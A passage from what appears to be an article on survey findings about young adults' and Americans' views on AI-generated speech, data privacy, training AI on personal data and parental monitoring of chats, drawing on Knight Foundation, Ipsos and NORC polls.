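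The young adults in Knight's survey disagree with TechFreedom and think the First Amendment shouldn't protect AI-generated content. Ipsos also found that few of them support letting AI generate material that could be offensive or biased. They put a high priority on the privacy of their own data, so they would probably support the limits on selling it and training AI on it more readily than parental monitoring. But as adults they no longer need a parent's permission, and high school students may feel even more strongly about being watched.

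In a poll published in September 2026 by Knight Foundation (2026) and NORC, nine in ten Americans of all ages wanted the government to act on data privacy, and 63% said politicians pay too little attention to technology and AI. Concern was common in both parties. Respondents also said which institutions they trust to handle user safety, free speech and privacy, but Knight's short summary doesn't give their answers. The support for action on data privacy also doesn't show whom people want to stop from seeing chats, since a mother who wants to read her son's chats and a son who wants nobody to read them could both support it.
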